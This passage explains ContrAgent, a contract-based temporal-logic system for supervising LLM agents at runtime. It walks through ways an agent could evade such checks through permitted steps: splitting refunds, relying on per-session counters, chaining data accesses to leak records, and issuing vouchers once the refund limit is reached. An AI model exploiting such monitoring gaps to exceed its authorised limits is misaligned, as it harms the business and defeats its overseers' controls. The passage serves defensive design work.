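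*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that writes each requirement on an agent as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. For instance, if the company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent will issue refunds only within the authorised limit. Before the agent starts work, ContrAgent checks that each contract can be satisfied and searches the whole set for conflicts. The search is needed because ContrAgent runs a separate checker for each contract during a session, so two incompatible contracts could each appear satisfiable until the agent broke one of them.

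Xiao and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds and the guarantee is a safety property, checking actions live reveals the same violations as checking the recorded session afterwards. A company can therefore test its rules on old records before using them to block actions.

### Harm made of permitted steps

Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above $500. An agent that issues ten refunds of $100 never breaks this rule, yet it pays out $1,000 without approval. To prevent this, the rule has to cover the total:

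always (refunds so far + this refund ≤ $500, or a manager has approved)

Plain temporal logic cannot add up amounts, so ContrAgent adds counters for quantities such as the number of calls to a tool or the tokens consumed. Before each action, it compares the current count with a limit, and the temporal rule treats the result as an ordinary true-or-false fact. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, notes that plain temporal logic also cannot calculate rates, such as the share of false alarms over a moving period.

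ContrAgent's counters cover a single session. If the agent handles each customer request in a new session, the count resets to zero each time, and the agent could pay out ten times the limit over ten sessions. The designers would need to keep the total in a shared database and prevent two agents from both spending the last $100 at the same moment.

Other harms come from combinations of actions and can't be measured by a single total. An agent might have permission to read customer records, write to a shared folder and give a supplier access to that folder. Each action is usually harmless, but together they can disclose the records to the supplier. A temporal rule can forbid this combination if someone has thought of it and the system tracks where the data went. Similarly, an agent that has reached its refund limit can keep issuing vouchers if nobody thought to count them towards the limit.
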